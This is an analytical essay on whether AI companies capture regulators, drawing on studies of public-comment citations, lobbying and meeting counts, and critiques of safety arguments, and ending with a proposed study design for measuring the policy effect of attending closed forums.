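US agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and they publish most of what they receive. Researchers can compare these public comments with private meetings. Some people fear that companies use the comments for "information capture", swamping regulators with technical material that only the companies can produce.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract every source the commenters cited and to help classify the sources.

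Businesses provide less documented evidence in their comments than most other organisations. In the researchers' statistical model, a comment of typical length cites about four sources if it comes from a business, nearly seven if it comes from a trade association, and about nine if it comes from a university, civil society group or government body. Universities cite research articles about eight times as often as businesses do.

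About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but that was not unusual. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Businesses differed more in the kind of research they cited. When they cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

These results are some evidence against information capture through public comments, but they do not show that companies lack influence over the rules. A company that can explain its position to an official in person has less need to put it in writing. It may also say different things in the two settings. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

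The number of citations is also a crude measure of a comment's value. A regulator could learn more from one unpublished test result from a developer than from nine articles. The business category covers companies of every kind, not only AI developers. Tran and colleagues removed short and duplicate comments, which left out most individuals and the mass letter-writing campaigns that unions and consumer groups often organise. Many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not test whether any of the evidence changed an agency's mind.

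### Who gets meetings with officials

Industry makes up a larger share of private meetings than of public comments, at least in Brussels. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023. The group found that 77% were with industry. In the Commission's 2021 public consultation on the AI Act, companies and business associations sent just over half of the contributions.

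The difference is consistent with the complaint that outsiders do worse in private settings, but the consultation is an imperfect comparison because it took place before ChatGPT existed. By 2023 the Act was in its final negotiations and covered products that hundreds of companies wanted to sell, so more companies had a reason to ask for a meeting.

The American figures are similar. The consumer group Public Citizen found that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and that the number of AI lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. Both groups want tighter limits on corporate influence, and their results depend partly on how they classify bodies such as company-funded think tanks, but they worked from public records that anyone can check.

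Industry's share of meetings does not show how much influence it has. Ten companies may ask for ten incompatible things, while a trade union federation can convey the views of millions of members in one meeting. Data on who asked for a meeting and did not get one would help show whether officials favoured industry. If industry got 77% of the meetings after making 50% of the requests, officials were favouring it, but if it made 90% of the requests, they were favouring everyone else. The count also covers only registered meetings.

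### Do safety arguments serve the companies?

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, which Dickinson cites, Metcalf (2025) gives three reasons why AI is unusually prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms control most of the resources. These conditions make capture easier but are not evidence that it has happened. Critics go further and argue that AI safety itself has become a means of capture, though they disagree about how.

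Some believe companies use safety work to hold off binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how this could happen with evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. A company presents its evaluations as rigorous and promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. But it also says the science of evaluation is too young to write into law. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, often with the company's help or money. Their involvement makes the voluntary promises look more credible and a binding law seem less urgent.

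Yew and Judge find these arguments in the companies' own documents. Responding in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Google argued that the EU's AI Act should not cover open-source software because such software was so important to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it.

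The Google example comes closest to showing influence, because the company requested a change and the law later changed to match. But many universities and small developers also use open-source software and had their own reasons to want an exemption. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, or show that these arguments in particular persuaded an official. The companies may also have been right that the tests were immature.

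Other critics fear the opposite, that safety arguments will produce so many rules that only large companies can afford to follow them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares this to the alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers". In the classic story, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competitors. Safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large AI developers the bootleggers.

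The usual reply to the concern that AI developers seek rules to hold back competitors is that they mostly lobby against rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI lobbied the EU to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would protect them from competitors. Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. One of them thought it made little sense to worry about regulatory barriers when a single training run could cost billions of dollars.

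This reply counts against the R Street Institute's theory but not against Yew and Judge's, since a company that uses safety work to avoid regulation would also lobby against rules. A company could use both strategies. Another expert suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up.

A second reply is that the developers oppose one another, as they did over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Companies with a common plan to use safety rules against newcomers would presumably have agreed on it. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic viewed the bill favourably only after legislators had weakened it, and that companies can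 disagree about one bill while all preferring voluntary standards to strict laws.

The dispute also affects who counts as an independent safety voice. Yew and Judge point to the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research by people it calls independent but gets part of its money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher with one small grant from the fund may be as critical of the companies as anyone, but a laboratory that gets most of its budget from the fund would not meet the definition of independence used here, even if no company employed its staff.

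A developer that thinks the science is too immature to set safety thresholds could still support a law requiring it to publish its test results. If it opposes that law too, the immaturity of the science is probably not its main objection.

### How a study could link attendance to policy

A study of a closed forum would have to estimate what officials would have done if they had stayed at home. One workable design has six steps:

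1. Choose a policy and list what the companies want from it before looking at the outcome, so that a lucky match does not count as influence. Public comments and lobbying records can supply the list.
2. Compare officials who attended with officials whom the organisers invited but who did not go, so that both groups are people the organisers wanted.
3. Record both groups' positions before and after the meeting. If support for the companies' requests rises from 40% to 60% among those who attended, and from 40% to 55% among those who did not, the estimated effect of attending is five percentage points, not 20.
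4. Check whether the text of the policy changed. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official who mentions an idea has not necessarily acted on it.
5. Use diaries, lobbying registers and donation records to find out what other contact each official had with the companies.
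6. Ask people who do not know which officials attended to judge the changes. Birhane and colleagues' readers often disagreed at first about what counted as capture, which shows how much depends on the person judging.

Dialog's records would suit this design better than Bilderberg's lists because they include people who registered for a retreat and later withdrew. But the withdrawals are not random. Some people dropped out after the leak and the protests, and an official who worries about bad publicity may also be more cautious about helping a technology company. The cancellation of the Powerscourt retreat could have provided a better comparison group, since it affected everyone who still planned to go. But if the retreat went ahead at the other venue, that group does not exist.

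The small number of officials is a more serious obstacle. If 20% of officials who stay at home moved towards the companies' position within a year, compared with 30% of those who attend, a standard statistical test would need about 290 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole 2026 Bilderberg Meeting had 128 participants, and many of them were not officials. If attendance raised the figure from 20% to 50%, about 40 officials in each group would be enough. A study of one forum could therefore detect a large effect, but would probably miss a modest one unless it combined many years of meetings.

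Organisers could make the research much easier by drawing lots for a forum's last few seats when more officials want to attend than there are places. Chance alone would then decide which of those officials attended, and researchers could compare the winners with the losers over several years. They would need only the two lists of names and the officials' later decisions, so guests could still speak under the Chatham House Rule.
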